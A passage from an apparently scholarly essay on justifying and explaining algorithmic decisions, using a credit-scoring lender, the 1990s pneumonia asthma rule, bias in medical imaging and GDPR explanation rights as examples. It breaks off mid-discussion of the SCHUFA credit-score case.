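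The calculation counts only the lender's money. Suppose a borrower gains 1,000 from a loan she repays and suffers harm worth 3,000 if she defaults. If we add these to the lender's own gains and losses, the threshold becomes 2,000 / (2,000 + 12,000), or about 14.3%, and the applicant narrowly qualifies for the loan. Such figures are hard to estimate, and a private lender may argue that it has no duty to count them. A hospital or a benefits agency could hardly argue this, because it exists to serve the people it decides about.

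The lender could also charge riskier applicants more instead of refusing them. A loan that earned 1,465 if repaid would break even at a 14% chance of default, provided the higher price did not cause more defaults. But Selbst and Barocas warn that a predatory lender could use the same prediction to find vulnerable people and charge them more than the risk requires. We can condemn that policy without knowing how the model works.

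### Exceptions and the decision to automate

Some applicants need a person to look at their case. Selbst and Barocas imagine a credit union, with higher thresholds than the lender's, that asks its officers to review anyone whose chance of default is between 40% and 60%. A similar lender might also review people whom the model can't score with confidence. To defend such a rule, the lender has to show that its officers learn information the model lacks and are free to act on it. The experiments on advice give reason to doubt this, since people often accepted wrong recommendations. A log of which decisions officers changed, for whom and why, would help show whether the reviews work. If officers reviewed 500 refusals and reversed two, either the model was nearly always right or they had stopped checking the cases properly.

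The lender also has to justify using a score at all by comparing it with the alternative. Before credit scoring, lenders worked with borrowers throughout the life of a loan to make sure they repaid, and banks first adopted scores to save that expense. Selbst and Barocas suggest that a lender returning to the old practice would probably have to charge everyone more. That is a reasonable argument for automation, but the lender would have to support it with estimates of the costs and of how borrowers fare under each system.

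Justifying a system for one use doesn't justify it for another. When Chicago sought funding for a list of the 400 people most likely to be involved in violent crime, it said it would offer them more social services, but Selbst and Barocas report that the city only targeted them for surveillance. The designers of COMPAS originally wanted to find out who would need support after leaving prison, not whom to detain before trial. An organisation should therefore record the use it has approved and justify the system again if that use changes.

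### Why the people who made the choices should answer

Organisations sometimes plead that nobody can understand their systems. Kroll regards this as an evasion, and his argument can be put as follows:

1. An organisation that uses a system for some purpose has judged it fit for that purpose.
2. If the organisation had grounds for that judgement, it can state them and others can check them.
3. If it had none, using the system was malpractice.
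4. Therefore inscrutability does not excuse the organisation from justifying its use of the system.

We can hold designers and organisations to a standard of care even if nobody could have foreseen a particular bad result. We do the same in malpractice cases, where we penalise doctors who fall below the standard of care even though they can't foresee every outcome. But an organisation can have good grounds for using a system without being able to explain each result.

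In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) accept that gap. They distinguish a motivating reason, which moves someone to act, from a normative reason, which counts in favour of acting. When an appeal court reviews a trial judge's decision, it usually examines the reasons she gave, not what actually moved her. They argue that we can likewise trust a reliable model that nobody understands, provided its use is justifiable.

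They also argue that understanding a rule is not enough to make us trust it. For example, a rule for allocating organs might be perfectly clear and still penalise people for driving red sports cars. In another example, 100 people are waiting for kidneys. Fifty are white, in their fifties and in poor health, and fifty are Black, in their twenties and in good health. An algorithm puts all the white patients first. Tom, a Black patient in 57th place, needs someone to give a moral justification for that order, which neither LIME nor SHAP can provide.

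But the comparison with appeal courts is too generous to designers. The trial judge had to give her reasons when she decided, and Babic and colleagues concede that evidence of a bribe would be relevant. A lender might choose its most profitable model first and look for respectable reasons later. Reasons found later can still be good, but a lender that looks for them after choosing is likely to leave out the evidence against its choice, so it matters when designers write their records.

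Gillis and Simons (2019) argue in *Explanation < Justification* that an organisation is accountable when it must justify its choices to someone with real powers of oversight and enforcement. They imagine a driver, paralysed in a crash, who asks why it happened and receives a report on the forces that loosened a wheel. The driver wants a justification from Ford, which had serviced the car a month earlier. Gillis and Simons suspect that technology companies would welcome demands for technical explanations. Facebook could let users change their recorded sex or location and see how their news feeds change. Many users would feel that Facebook had explained itself, even though it had not said why it ranks posts by engagement.

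Gillis and Simons want organisations to justify their systems mainly to regulators, because individuals struggle with even simple disclosures. A regulator can demand a lender's loss figures, but it won't know that an applicant interrupted her application to collect her daughter from school. Kolarova and Schmude divide the work better, giving the people affected justifications they can dispute while keeping institutions responsible for checking the system.

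Kolarova and Schmude's example is a system that Austria's public employment agency planned to use to rate jobseekers' prospects. One information sheet would give jobseekers arguments for and against the claim that a wrong rating could harm them. Another would list the ethical principles that the agency said had guided it. A list like that could easily become advertising, and Kolarova and Schmude suggest adding a sheet on whether the agency had kept to its principles.

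Selbst and Barocas describe a document that could serve both regulators and the public, modelled on the environmental impact statement, which originated in a US law of 1970. The designers would describe the option they chose and those they rejected, predict the effects of each and of doing nothing, and publish a draft for comment. Strandburg expects such a duty to help even before anyone reads the document, because people tend to take more care over work they must show to others.

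### Choosing among equally accurate models

A record of rejected options is especially useful when several models would serve the lender equally well. Suppose the lender tests two models on 1,000 past borrowers whose outcomes it knows, and each model gets 900 right. If both are wrong about the same 60 people, each is also wrong about 40 people whom the other gets right. The models therefore disagree about 80 people, who would get a loan under one and be refused under the other.

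Now suppose each model refuses 60 people who would have repaid and accepts 40 who default. Either model's mistakes cost the lender 60 × 1,000 + 40 × 9,000 = 420,000. People who speak English as a second language make up a quarter of those who would have repaid. They account for 30 of the 60 wrongful refusals under the first model and 15 under the second, in proportion to their numbers. The lender has no financial reason to prefer the first model. If it uses that model without having looked for another, it can't claim that the extra burden on these applicants was unavoidable.

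The lender therefore has a duty to search. US discrimination law supports this conclusion, since one of its tests is whether an equally effective practice would have done less harm to a protected group. Selbst and Barocas note that documentation would make such alternatives obvious.

The duty must have limits, because designers can always train one more model. A lender could decide in advance which harms it will compare and how many models it will try, and stop when further attempts bring little improvement. It should then test its chosen model on fresh cases, because the best of several hundred models may have scored well on the first set by chance. A small lender that buys its scores may be unable to do any of this and would have to ask its supplier for evidence of a search.

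Even after a thorough search, some individuals get arbitrary results. In the earlier example, 30 of the lender's 100 models would have accepted the woman. The lender could send cases like hers to an officer, as the credit union does with scores near its threshold. If it still refuses her, it should not tell her that refusal was the only result her data could support.

### Paperwork, suppliers and secrets

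An organisation could keep all these records and still treat people badly. The designers of the health score could have written a complete file in which they named cost as the target, explained that costs were easy to measure, and reported good accuracy. Even with such a responsible-looking file, Black patients would still have received less help.

Designers who expect regulators or litigants to read their files also have a reason to write to protect themselves. Gillis and Simons quote the political theorist Craig Borowiak's warning that institutions of accountability can mask abuses by making them look legitimate, but set the problem aside. It is too important to set aside if the public has to rely on documents the designers wrote.

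One remedy is to ask for evidence that is harder to revise afterwards. Kroll values software tests for this purpose, because engineers write them to check whether a system meets its specification, and reviewers can read them alongside the code. But popular methods of developing software in short cycles reward speed and discourage teams from thinking deeply about consequences, so many teams may have little such evidence. Outsiders also need to check the system's results against a measure the designers didn't choose, as Obermeyer and his co-authors did with patients' illnesses.

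Responsibility can also be lost when a system's supplier and its user each assign it to the other. The maker of the health score could say that it had sold an accurate prediction of costs and that hospitals had chosen to use it as a measure of need. A hospital could reply that it had trusted a specialist supplier. Strandburg observes that many organisations buy these tools because they have no data scientists of their own, and that confidentiality agreements often severely limit what they learn about how the supplier developed them.

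The supplier has to defend the target, the data and the tests, because it chose them. An organisation that uses the system has to defend relying on those choices for its own purpose, and should refuse to buy the system if the contract doesn't give it access to the records it needs. It can also check some things without the supplier's help. For example, a hospital can use its own patients' scores and medical records to see whether Black and white patients with equal scores are equally ill.

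Trade secrecy gives suppliers a stronger reason to withhold their code than to withhold the reasons for their choices. Selbst and Barocas point out that designers can describe their choices without disclosing the model. They accept that firms may still be reluctant to publish their strategy and values. The lender's loss figures, for example, would interest a competitor. Firms could show such material to a regulator or a court in confidence. EU data protection law takes this approach, requiring an impact assessment when data processing is likely to create a high risk to people's rights. The organisation can keep the assessment private, but must consult the regulator if it indicates a high risk.

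### Whether checks change anything

Researchers have shown that checking a target need not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (2025) tested a method called AEquity on the problem that Obermeyer and his co-authors had found. Using data on 1,024 patients, about 3% of those available, it compared total costs, avoidable costs and active chronic conditions as possible targets. The study reports that this sample was enough to identify the least biased of the three. However, these researchers already knew of the bias, and an organisation that doesn't suspect bias may never run the test.

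*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* suggests why nobody caught the problem earlier. Data scientists may not have realised how strongly costs reflect unequal access. Compliance staff may not have known how to compare results between groups, and clinicians may not have known that a low score could result from years of too little treatment. This is conjecture, but it exposes a weakness in mandatory assessments. An organisation can comply with the law without changing anything if nobody who signs the form knows what to look for.

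The manufacturer of the health score did work on a fairer version, but the circumstances were unusual. Obermeyer and his co-authors explain, in the opening pages that Stoyanovich and Wood reprint, that outside researchers can seldom examine a commercial algorithm closely enough to learn why it produces unequal results. This team had detailed data on a product already in use, and the manufacturer cooperated. They reported an improvement in the scores, but a further study would be needed to show whether more Black patients then received help.

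Stopping one system may also have little effect on others. The Austrian authorities halted the jobseeker system in 2020, but Kolarova and Schmude report that comparable systems are still in use elsewhere in Europe.

### When designers do not know why a pattern holds

Selbst and Barocas imagine a lender whose model uses social media data. The data predict default reliably, but the model disproportionately rejects Black applicants, and some of them sue. Their lawyer asks the chief engineer what social media has to do with creditworthiness, and she can only answer that "the data says so". She could invent a story, such as that people resemble their friends and these applicants' friends have poor credit, but she knows the story might have nothing to do with the real pattern.

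Some legal scholars think the lender should lose at that point, but Selbst and Barocas would let the engineer explain why her team used the data. The team's records might show that the model treated Black applicants even worse without the data. That would be a strong defence, because banning the data would hurt the people who were suing. The records might instead show that more obviously relevant information was too expensive to collect. That defence is weaker, and a court would have to ask how much the lender had saved and who was worse off as a result.

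Neither defence shows that the pattern will last. Strandburg notes that when officials write a rule in ordinary language, readers can use common sense and analogy to anticipate some cases where it will go wrong. They can't do this with an inscrutable model. Statistical tests are a poor substitute, because a model can pass every test on past data and still fail when circumstances change.

The lender's rule about form-filling could have this fault. If the pattern came only from the month when the website was slow, the designers could test the model on that month's records and find that including form time improved its predictions. They could then document the test and defend their choice honestly. Someone would have to check the website's logs to discover the mistake.

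## Unexplained regularities as a reason for human inquiry

Whoever checks the website's logs is studying the website, and no amount of work on the model would tell her what the logs contain. On one view, this is the usual situation with machine learning. A regularity, meaning a statistical relation that a model uses to predict, shows people that there is something to explain, and the explaining is their job. The argument goes like this:

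1. A model that predicts well shows that a relation held in the records its designers used.
2. Why it held depends on things outside the model, such as borrowers' lives, doctors' habits and the way clerks keep records.
3. Whether it will still hold once an organisation acts on it depends on why it held.
4. Therefore an organisation that wants to act on the relation has reason to find out why it held, and somebody has to look outside the model to do so.

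On this view, designers must still answer for their choices, and decision-makers for their decisions. The argument doesn't settle the harder question of how much anyone must find out before using the regularity.

### The asthma rule

In the 1990s a group of American researchers wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Home treatment costs less, and hospitals are dangerous for people with weak immune systems. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) compared eight ways of predicting which patients would die. They used the records of 14,199 adults treated at 78 hospitals in 1987 and 1988, about 11% of whom had died.

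One of the eight methods produced rules that people could read. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives the example that a patient whose systolic blood pressure is below 60 is at high risk. Another rule startled the researchers. According to *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), the program learned from one of the project's datasets that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

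The pattern was real. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and according to Caruana and colleagues, this treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. A hospital that sent asthma patients home because of the rule would have withdrawn the treatment that lowered their death rate.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which nobody could interpret. On one dataset, a network scored 0.86 on a common measure of accuracy, the chance that a model ranks a patient who died or became dangerously ill as riskier than one who did not. Logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted inputs, scored 0.77. The researchers assumed that the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, and they knew ways to remove it. They still refused to try the networks on patients because they couldn't tell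 what else was wrong. If pregnant women had also received especially aggressive treatment, for example, a network would recommend sending them home. The team chose logistic regression. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could correct that by changing one weight.

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed the 14,199 records with a more accurate readable model, which shows the effect of each input on a graph. They found the asthma pattern again and two that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to protect patients, and the researchers suspected the same cause. The graph for heart rate was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute because the records contained no heart rates in that range. Staff had entered zero for 91% of patients, to show that the rate was normal or that nobody had measured it.

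Readable models helped the researchers notice all this, as Rudin would expect, but noticing also depended on what they already believed. Doctors expect asthma to make pneumonia worse, so a rule to the contrary looked wrong at once. Nobody has a comparable expectation about how long people take to fill in loan applications, so a lender could read that rule every day without alarm.

The explanation came from knowledge of what hospitals do, not from reading the rule. Caruana and colleagues give no figures for how many asthma patients went to intensive care or how similar patients fared elsewhere. In slides for a 2017 talk, *Transparent ML*, Caruana adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. If intensive care keeps these patients alive, sending them home could kill them, but if they survive because they arrive earlier in the illness, some might do well at home with antibiotics. Both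 explanations may be partly true, and a hospital would need further evidence to know how much each contributes.

### What the death rate leaves out

A correct prediction can lead to a disastrous decision, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose asthma patients die at a rate of 5% under the intensive care they now get, while other patients die at 10%. Without intensive care, 20% of the asthma patients would die. A model trained on the hospital's records correctly gives asthma patients a 5% risk. If the hospital relies on that figure to send 1,000 of them home, 200 will die instead of the 50 it expects.

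The 5% is a fact about asthma patients and their treatment together. If *s* is the share who get intensive care, their overall death rate is:

0.05 × *s* + 0.20 × (1 − *s*)

When every asthma patient gets intensive care, *s* is 1 and the rate is 5%. As the hospital sends more of them home, *s* falls and the rate rises towards 20%. The model predicts how often patients die under the present policy, but the hospital needs to know how often they would die under a different one. Statisticians call this a causal question because it concerns the effect of an action.

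Testing the model on more records of the same kind can't reveal the problem. At one setting, the rules that Ambrosino and colleagues tested labelled 1,521 of 4,352 patients as low-risk, and only 15 of those patients died, about the 1% level the project's clinicians had asked for. But hospitals had treated all 1,521 as inpatients. Ambrosino and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that using the rules to choose patients for home treatment means assuming that low-risk patients would do no worse at home.

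The same gap between prediction and causation appears where nobody is receiving treatment. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, imagine a researcher who uses data from Portuguese schools to predict pupils' marks in mathematics from their marks in Portuguese. Her formula is:

predicted mathematics mark = 10.46 + 0.77 × (points above the average in Portuguese)

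A pupil two points above average in Portuguese therefore has a predicted mathematics mark of 12. But giving a pupil enough extra Portuguese lessons to gain two points might not raise her mathematics mark by 1.54 points, because pupils with attentive parents may do better in both subjects. The formula is easy to read, but as Freiesleben and colleagues stress, interpreting a model reveals only associations unless researchers add further assumptions.

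### Understanding the model and understanding the world

The philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that the main obstacle to learning from a model is link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent, rather than the model's complexity. *Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) discusses her main example, the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. In the model, residents move house when too few of their neighbours resemble them, and separate districts form even if everyone's preference is mild. Whether the model helps us understand a real city depends on evidence about why people there move, not on how a programmer writes the code.

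Sullivan compares two image classifiers to show that equally complex models can differ in this respect. One detects skin cancer from photographs, and dermatologists have long known that a mole's appearance is related to disease. The other supposedly detects people's sexual orientation from their faces. Little independent evidence connects face shape to orientation, and the classifier may be responding to grooming or how people pose for photographs.

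The asthma rule supports her, since the researchers understood the rule perfectly before they knew why it held. But Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart reply that her claim is true only for a weak kind of understanding. Boge and Mosig agree with them, citing AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. A lot of good evidence connects its predictions to real proteins, so there is little link uncertainty. But it doesn't explain how a protein folds into its shape, so biologists have learned a great deal about which shapes exist and much less about why.

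Boge and Mosig think investigators need to know which features of the data a model relies on, though not how it processes them. Particle physicists have identified such features without examining a model's internal workings. They gave a network some physically meaningful quantities as extra inputs, and its performance hardly improved. When they removed the information about those quantities from the data, its performance collapsed. The network had evidently been extracting that information from the original data. A lender could similarly remove all language-related information from its data and test whether form-filling time still predicts default. If it didn't, investigators would know to examine the role of language next.

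The two kinds of understanding also serve different purposes. Boge argues in *Understanding (and) Machine Learning's Black Box Explanation Problems* that scientists ultimately want to understand the phenomenon, while doctors want to save lives and courts want to establish who is responsible. This distinction is a useful warning against expecting one explanation to satisfy everyone, but it separates science from medicine too sharply. In the pneumonia project, a hospital had to understand the phenomenon to save lives.

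The history of scurvy shows the practical value of explanations. As Boge and Mosig recount, the naval surgeon James Lind showed in the eighteenth century that lemons cured the disease, and the British navy gave every sailor a daily ration from 1797. Yet the remedy kept failing for more than a century. Suppliers boiled the juice to preserve it or stored it in copper, and the navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. These changes made the juice much less effective, but nobody could have known that without knowing which substance in the lemon cured scurvy. Chemists identified that substance, vitamin C, in the 1930s. London's point about aspirin, that doctors can rightly use a remedy they can't explain, is therefore safest when nobody changes the remedy.

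In *The Hidden Costs of Automated Thinking*, a 2019 essay in *The New Yorker*, the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain uses the term "intellectual debt" for accepting an answer now and putting off the explanation, as the navy did. One unexplained drug may be manageable, but Zittrain worries more about many unexplained systems acting on one another's outputs. His example is a book about flies that two sellers offered on Amazon in 2011 for more than a million dollars. One seller's software kept its price just below the other's, while the other's kept its price about 27% above the first, so each round of repricing multiplied both prices by about 1.27. At that rate, a book that started at 100 dollars would pass a million after 39 rounds.

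Each seller's rule was simple and made sense by itself. Scoring models could interact in the same way with less obvious results. If a lender refuses people who fill in forms slowly, some of them will borrow elsewhere at ruinous rates and default, and a second firm's model will then learn from their records that slow form-fillers are bad risks. The comparison with debt understates the problem in one respect, because borrowers normally repay their own loans, whereas applicants suffer much of the harm from a mistake when a lender leaves a pattern unexplained.

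### How to investigate a regularity

An investigation can begin with dull explanations, because they are common and cheap to check. For the lender's rule about form-filling, it might go as follows:

1. *Check the data.* A leak occurs when an input contains information that nobody would have at the time of the decision. For example, the recorded form time might include minutes that staff spent reopening the file after a borrower defaulted. Investigators would also look for zeros that mean "unknown", as in the heart-rate records, and for the slow month on the website.
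2. *Rule out selection and confounding.* Selection means that the records leave out some people in a way that creates or distorts the pattern. Confounding means that a third factor, such as illness, makes people both slower and more likely to default.
3. *Repeat the finding elsewhere.* The pattern should appear at another lender, with a different form and in a different year.
4. *Form a hypothesis that people can state and test.* "Slow applicants have disordered finances" is one. "The model found an interaction among 200 inputs" is not.
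5. *Test the hypothesis by intervention or on new data.*
6. *Decide whether to use the regularity, and for what.*

Selection can create a pattern in data that is absent from the population the data came from. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 people with asthma and 1,000 without it catch pneumonia, and asthma makes no difference to their chances of dying. Half of each group have a mild case and half a severe one, and 2% of the mild cases and 18% of the severe cases die. Cautious doctors admit everyone with asthma, but only the severe cases among the rest. The hospital's records show that 10% of asthma patients died and 18% of the others. A program trained on those records would learn to treat asthma as protective, even though intensive care played no part in the pattern.

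Step 4 is useful because the hypotheses make different predictions. If slow applicants have disordered finances, they should spend their extra time on the pages that ask for figures. If they are reading in a second language, they should be slow on the pages with the most text. If the website caused the delay, everyone should be slow on every page that month. The lender can check all three in an afternoon if it has kept a timing for each page. Boge describes another method, in which researchers try to reproduce a model's predictions with a second model built from quantities they understand. If the number of corrections an applicant makes to her figures predicts default as well as form time does, form time was probably a proxy for those corrections.

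Interventions are the best test of a causal hypothesis, but they aren't always permissible. Cooper and colleagues say that the ideal data would come from randomly assigning pneumonia patients to home or hospital, but they reject this as unethical because some severely ill people would be sent home. They suggest instead randomly choosing which doctors can consult the model's predictions, then comparing how the two groups' patients fare. The lender could run an experiment more easily, by offering a translated form to a randomly chosen half of its applicants. If language explains the pattern, many slow applicants should complete the form faster without becoming more likely to repay, and form time should predict default less well.

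When investigators can't intervene, they can look for records that cover the alternative. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) used records of patients whom doctors had treated, some at home and others in hospital. The best model would have sent home 394 of 686 test patients. Five of those 394 (1.3%) had died, needed intensive care or suffered severe complications. Doctors had sent only 280 home, and five of those (1.8%) had such an outcome. The model seemed able to keep more people out of hospital without extra harm.

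However, doctors had kept 132 of the model's 394 patients in hospital, and nobody knows how they would have done at home. We can infer from the study's figures that three of the five bad outcomes occurred among these 132 patients (2.3%) and two among the other 262 (0.8%). The numbers are tiny, but we would expect this difference if the doctors had noticed signs of danger that the model missed. The researchers call their results preliminary and ask for an experiment. They also cite a controlled trial with 1,743 patients, in which doctors who were given a different model's predictions used fewer hospital resources without harming patients. So investigators can test such a system ethically, although a trial like this shows only whether the predictions help, not why they are accurate.

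### Race in X-rays, pain in knees and faces in court

Four studies show how much investigators can learn when the pattern comes from a neural network that nobody can interpret. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Judy Gichoya and colleagues trained networks to identify patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task radiologists do not know how to do. On X-rays, the networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on the measure used for the pneumonia models, where 0.5 is chance. They also did well on images from other hospitals.

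To explain this, Gichoya and colleagues tested whether the networks were detecting body weight, or diseases that are more common in some groups. But body-mass index alone scored only 0.55 as a predictor of race, and the distribution of diseases scored 0.61. The networks could still often identify race even when the images were filtered until people could see almost nothing in them. The researchers ruled out several causes but did not find the right one.

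In a 2024 paper in *Nature Communications*, William Lotter found that the way hospitals take and process chest X-rays influences what such networks predict about race. This partly reflected differences in how the original datasets came about. Adjusting for these differences also reduced a known bias, in which diagnostic models missed disease more often in some groups. Lotter did not claim to have explained the whole effect, but his partial explanation had already identified something that hospitals could fix.

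Black patients with knee arthritis report more pain than white patients whose X-rays look equally bad to doctors. The extra pain might come from outside the knee, for instance from stress, or the standard grading system, which researchers developed decades ago in white British populations, might miss something in the knee. In *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (2021), Emma Pierson and colleagues investigated this disparity by training a network to predict from X-rays how much pain patients reported, rather than the grade a doctor would give.

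The standard grade accounted for only 9% of the racial gap in pain, while the network's score accounted for 43%. This suggests that much of the pain has a source that is visible in the knee, but the study did not establish what that source is. Gichoya's results are a reason to check whether the score also predicts pain among patients of the same race, because a network that partly detected race could account for some of the racial gap without measuring anything wrong with the knee. To find out whether the score should influence who gets a new knee, researchers would have to see whether patients with high scores benefit from surgery.

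In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (2024), Jens Ludwig and Sendhil Mullainathan designed a procedure for turning a network's predictions into hypotheses people can state. They studied judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, who decide whether to jail defendants before trial. A network given only the defendants' mug shots accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in these decisions. To find out what in the photos its predictions depended on, the researchers generated realistic artificial faces with software and altered each one gradually so that the predicted chance of jail rose or fell. They then showed people the resulting pairs and asked what had changed.

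Viewers said the people less likely to go to jail looked better groomed. The researchers then repeated the procedure to look for a feature other than grooming, and viewers noticed that those people also had fuller faces. Neither feature was simply a matter of race or of anything psychologists had already studied.

Buijsman and Durán (2024), in *Epistemic implications of machine learning models in science*, report an argument from Sanja Srećković and colleagues that opaque models can't lead to causal explanations, because nobody can extract the correlations they use and design experiments to test them. Ludwig and Mullainathan's work counters this argument, since they did extract two correlations, which they present as hypotheses. One of these, grooming, might matter only because it goes with something else that judges notice, such as a defendant's manner. An experimenter could test this by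 giving judges fictional cases that differ only in the photograph. If the judges did respond to grooming, that would explain their decisions but wouldn't justify jailing unkempt defendants.

### Using a regularity before anyone has explained it

Hospitals and banks have to rely on some regularities that aren't fully explained. Durán and Nico Formanek argue that we can justifiably believe a reliable model's output even when we don't understand the model. Buijsman and Durán list the kinds of evidence that can show reliability, including tests, checks that small changes don't upset the results, a record of past successes, and expert knowledge. They admit that the list doesn't settle how to combine the evidence, or over what range of cases a model is reliable. In one climate study, a network that had accurately imitated a physical model failed when the sea surface was more than 4 degrees warmer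 than in its training data.

Reliable predictions are not enough when the prediction leads to action. A pneumonia model could be right about inpatients for thirty years and become dangerous on the day a hospital used it to decide who became an inpatient. So it matters first whether acting on a regularity changes what produced it. A weather forecast is safe in this respect, because carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the rain. The cost of a mistake matters too, as does the possibility of undoing it. The same regularity can be fit for one use and unfit for another:

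| Use of the regularity | Could acting on it change what produced it? | Cost of a mistake | Can the decision-maker undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting deaths among asthma patients in order to plan next month's staffing | Hardly | A badly planned rota | Yes |
| Sending asthma patients home | Yes, because it removes intensive care | Deaths | No |
| Reminding slow form-fillers of their first payment | A little | An unnecessary message | Yes |
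| Refusing loans to slow form-fillers | Yes, because it may push them towards worse lenders | A lost flat or business | Sometimes |

The lender could begin sending reminders tomorrow. It has a much weaker case for refusing loans, which also prevents it from learning who would have repaid. If it refuses people because of an unexplained pattern, it should at least keep lending to a random sample of them, so that it can find out if the pattern fades.

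Even a small chance of having the wrong explanation can outweigh a large saving. In the 2005 pneumonia study, treatment cost 7,517 dollars in hospital and at most 421 at home, so sending 1,000 patients home would save about 7.1 million dollars. Under the invented death rates used earlier, 150 more of them would die if intensive care explains the asthma patients' good results. A hospital that sees only a 10% chance of this should still expect 15 extra deaths on average, or one for about every 470,000 dollars saved. Interviewing a few doctors about where they send asthma patients would cost almost nothing by comparison.

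Provisional use also needs an end date, or it will become permanent by default. The lender might use form time for a year while someone investigates, and drop the input if nobody has an explanation by then. It could extend the period if the pattern still held with a new form and a new group of applicants. That would be some evidence that the pattern doesn't depend on an accident, even if its cause is still unknown.

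### What inquiry cannot settle

Lenders make decisions every day, and an inquiry may take years. The navy would have been foolish to withhold lemons until chemists had found vitamin C, 136 years after it introduced the daily ration. Similarly, a hospital that ignores a good model while it investigates will keep admitting some people who would have been safer at home. This is a strong objection to requiring a full explanation before any use, but a weaker one to requiring the early steps of an inquiry. People who knew how hospitals treated asthma could explain the asthma rule without years of research, and the lender could check its website's logs in a morning.

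Lack of access and money is often a bigger problem. The pneumonia researchers had a grant from the US National Science Foundation, and a company had given them its database. Obermeyer and his co-authors also needed unusually good data to trace the bias in the health score. A journalist who suspects a lender's rule has a reason to investigate it, but has neither the records nor the power to run an experiment. The lender has both but may prefer not to know, because if its staff discover that form time stands in for language, they will have produced evidence for a discrimination claim.

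Explaining a pattern may not settle whether it is fair to use it. Suppose investigators establish that many slow applicants are caring for a sick relative. They fill in the form between interruptions, and they default more often because they have lost paid work through caring. The pattern is now well explained and likely to last, but it may still be unfair to refuse carers for that reason. The explanation lets applicants and lawmakers see that carers bear the burden and discuss whether they should. Before the inquiry, they could only have discussed how long applicants took to complete the form.

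Some regularities may have no explanation short enough to be useful. In *A Plea for Inexplicability* (2023), the writer David Weinberger argues that when a model works and nobody can explain how, the reason may be that the world itself is too complicated. Even everyday events, such as a restaurant running out of a particular dish, have too many entangled causes for anyone to trace. Machine learning can find useful patterns among such events by combining many tiny relations. On this view, our failure to explain these patterns is not a fault in the model or in us.

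A defender of complex models could add that we accept physics on much the same terms. A simple explanation of why physicists believe in the Higgs boson proves little, and an adequate one takes years of study. If a credit model's real reasons involve billions of numbers, perhaps understanding them just takes the same patience. But physicists have designed experiments that could have proved them wrong, and rival teams can check the results. A credit model has usually only matched past records, and no course of study would qualify an applicant to check it.

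Weinberger is probably right that some patterns can never be stated in a sentence. But "It works!", which he emphasizes, is incomplete until someone adds under what conditions. The pneumonia models worked as long as hospitals kept treating asthma patients as before. Weinberger also calls explanations tools that need only be accurate enough for the task at hand, which makes the investigators' work more manageable than his title suggests. To make the asthma rule safe, people only had to learn that these patients went to intensive care, not explain how lungs fight infection.

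Where investigators lack even a partial explanation of that kind, they can still find out which changes break the pattern by testing it on new forms, new places and new groups of people. An organisation that relies on such a pattern has to repeat the tests whenever circumstances change, for as long as it uses the pattern, and should not use it for decisions that it can't reverse.

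## Legal duties to explain a decision to the person affected

A lender can test its rule about form-filling for years without telling the woman it refused. Her right to an explanation depends largely on where she lives. In the European Union, she can use data protection law and a directive on consumer credit. In the United States, she can demand specific reasons under a federal credit statute. None of these laws entitles her to the loan if the lender doesn't answer.

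### Asking a European lender

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect across the EU in May 2018, places its duties on the organisation that decides why and how to process a person's data. Here that is the lender. Four of its articles bear on the refusal:

- *Articles 13 and 14* require the lender to tell applicants that it makes automated decisions, either when it collects their data or soon after it gets the data from someone else. It must include "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences for them.
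- *Article 15* lets the woman ask for the same information later, along with a copy of her data.
- *Article 22* forbids decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect someone, unless a contract makes them necessary, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If the lender relies on a contract or on consent, the woman can have a human being review the refusal, give her side and contest the result.

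The lender's refusal triggers all of these duties, because the software rejects everyone above 10% and nobody reads her application. The lender normally has one month to answer a request under Article 15, and can take two more if the request is complex. If it doesn't answer, she can go to court or complain to the national data protection authority, which can fine the lender and order it to reply. Meanwhile the refusal stands, and to change it she has to ask for a review.

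The articles leave open how much the lender must tell her about her own case. Goodman and Flaxman wrote in 2016 that the regulation would create a "right to explanation". Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi denied this in 2017. Their main argument went roughly as follows:

1. The regulation mentions an explanation of the decision reached only in Recital 71. Recitals help courts to interpret a law but do not bind anyone by themselves.
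2. Articles 13 and 14 apply when an organisation obtains the data, which is before it has decided anything. They can therefore only require a general account of how the system works.
3. Article 15 uses the same words, so it requires the same general account.
4. Therefore the woman can learn how the lender's system works, but not why it refused her.

The third step is the weakest. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied in the same year that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their rights, including the right to contest a decision. On that reading, the same words could require more from a lender that has already refused an applicant than from one that has just received her application.

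Some national courts nevertheless took a narrow view. Górski reports that an appeal court in Amsterdam and Austria's Federal Administrative Court required organisations to disclose only the weights their systems gave to each factor across all cases. Those weights could mislead an applicant with an unusual file, like the one in Kim and Routledge's example. Two cases about credit scores brought the question before the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice.

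### When a score is itself a decision

A lender refused someone a loan after receiving a score from SCHUFA, a German agency that sells credit scores. The applicant, called OQ in the court papers, asked SCHUFA how it had reached that score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret. It argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision.

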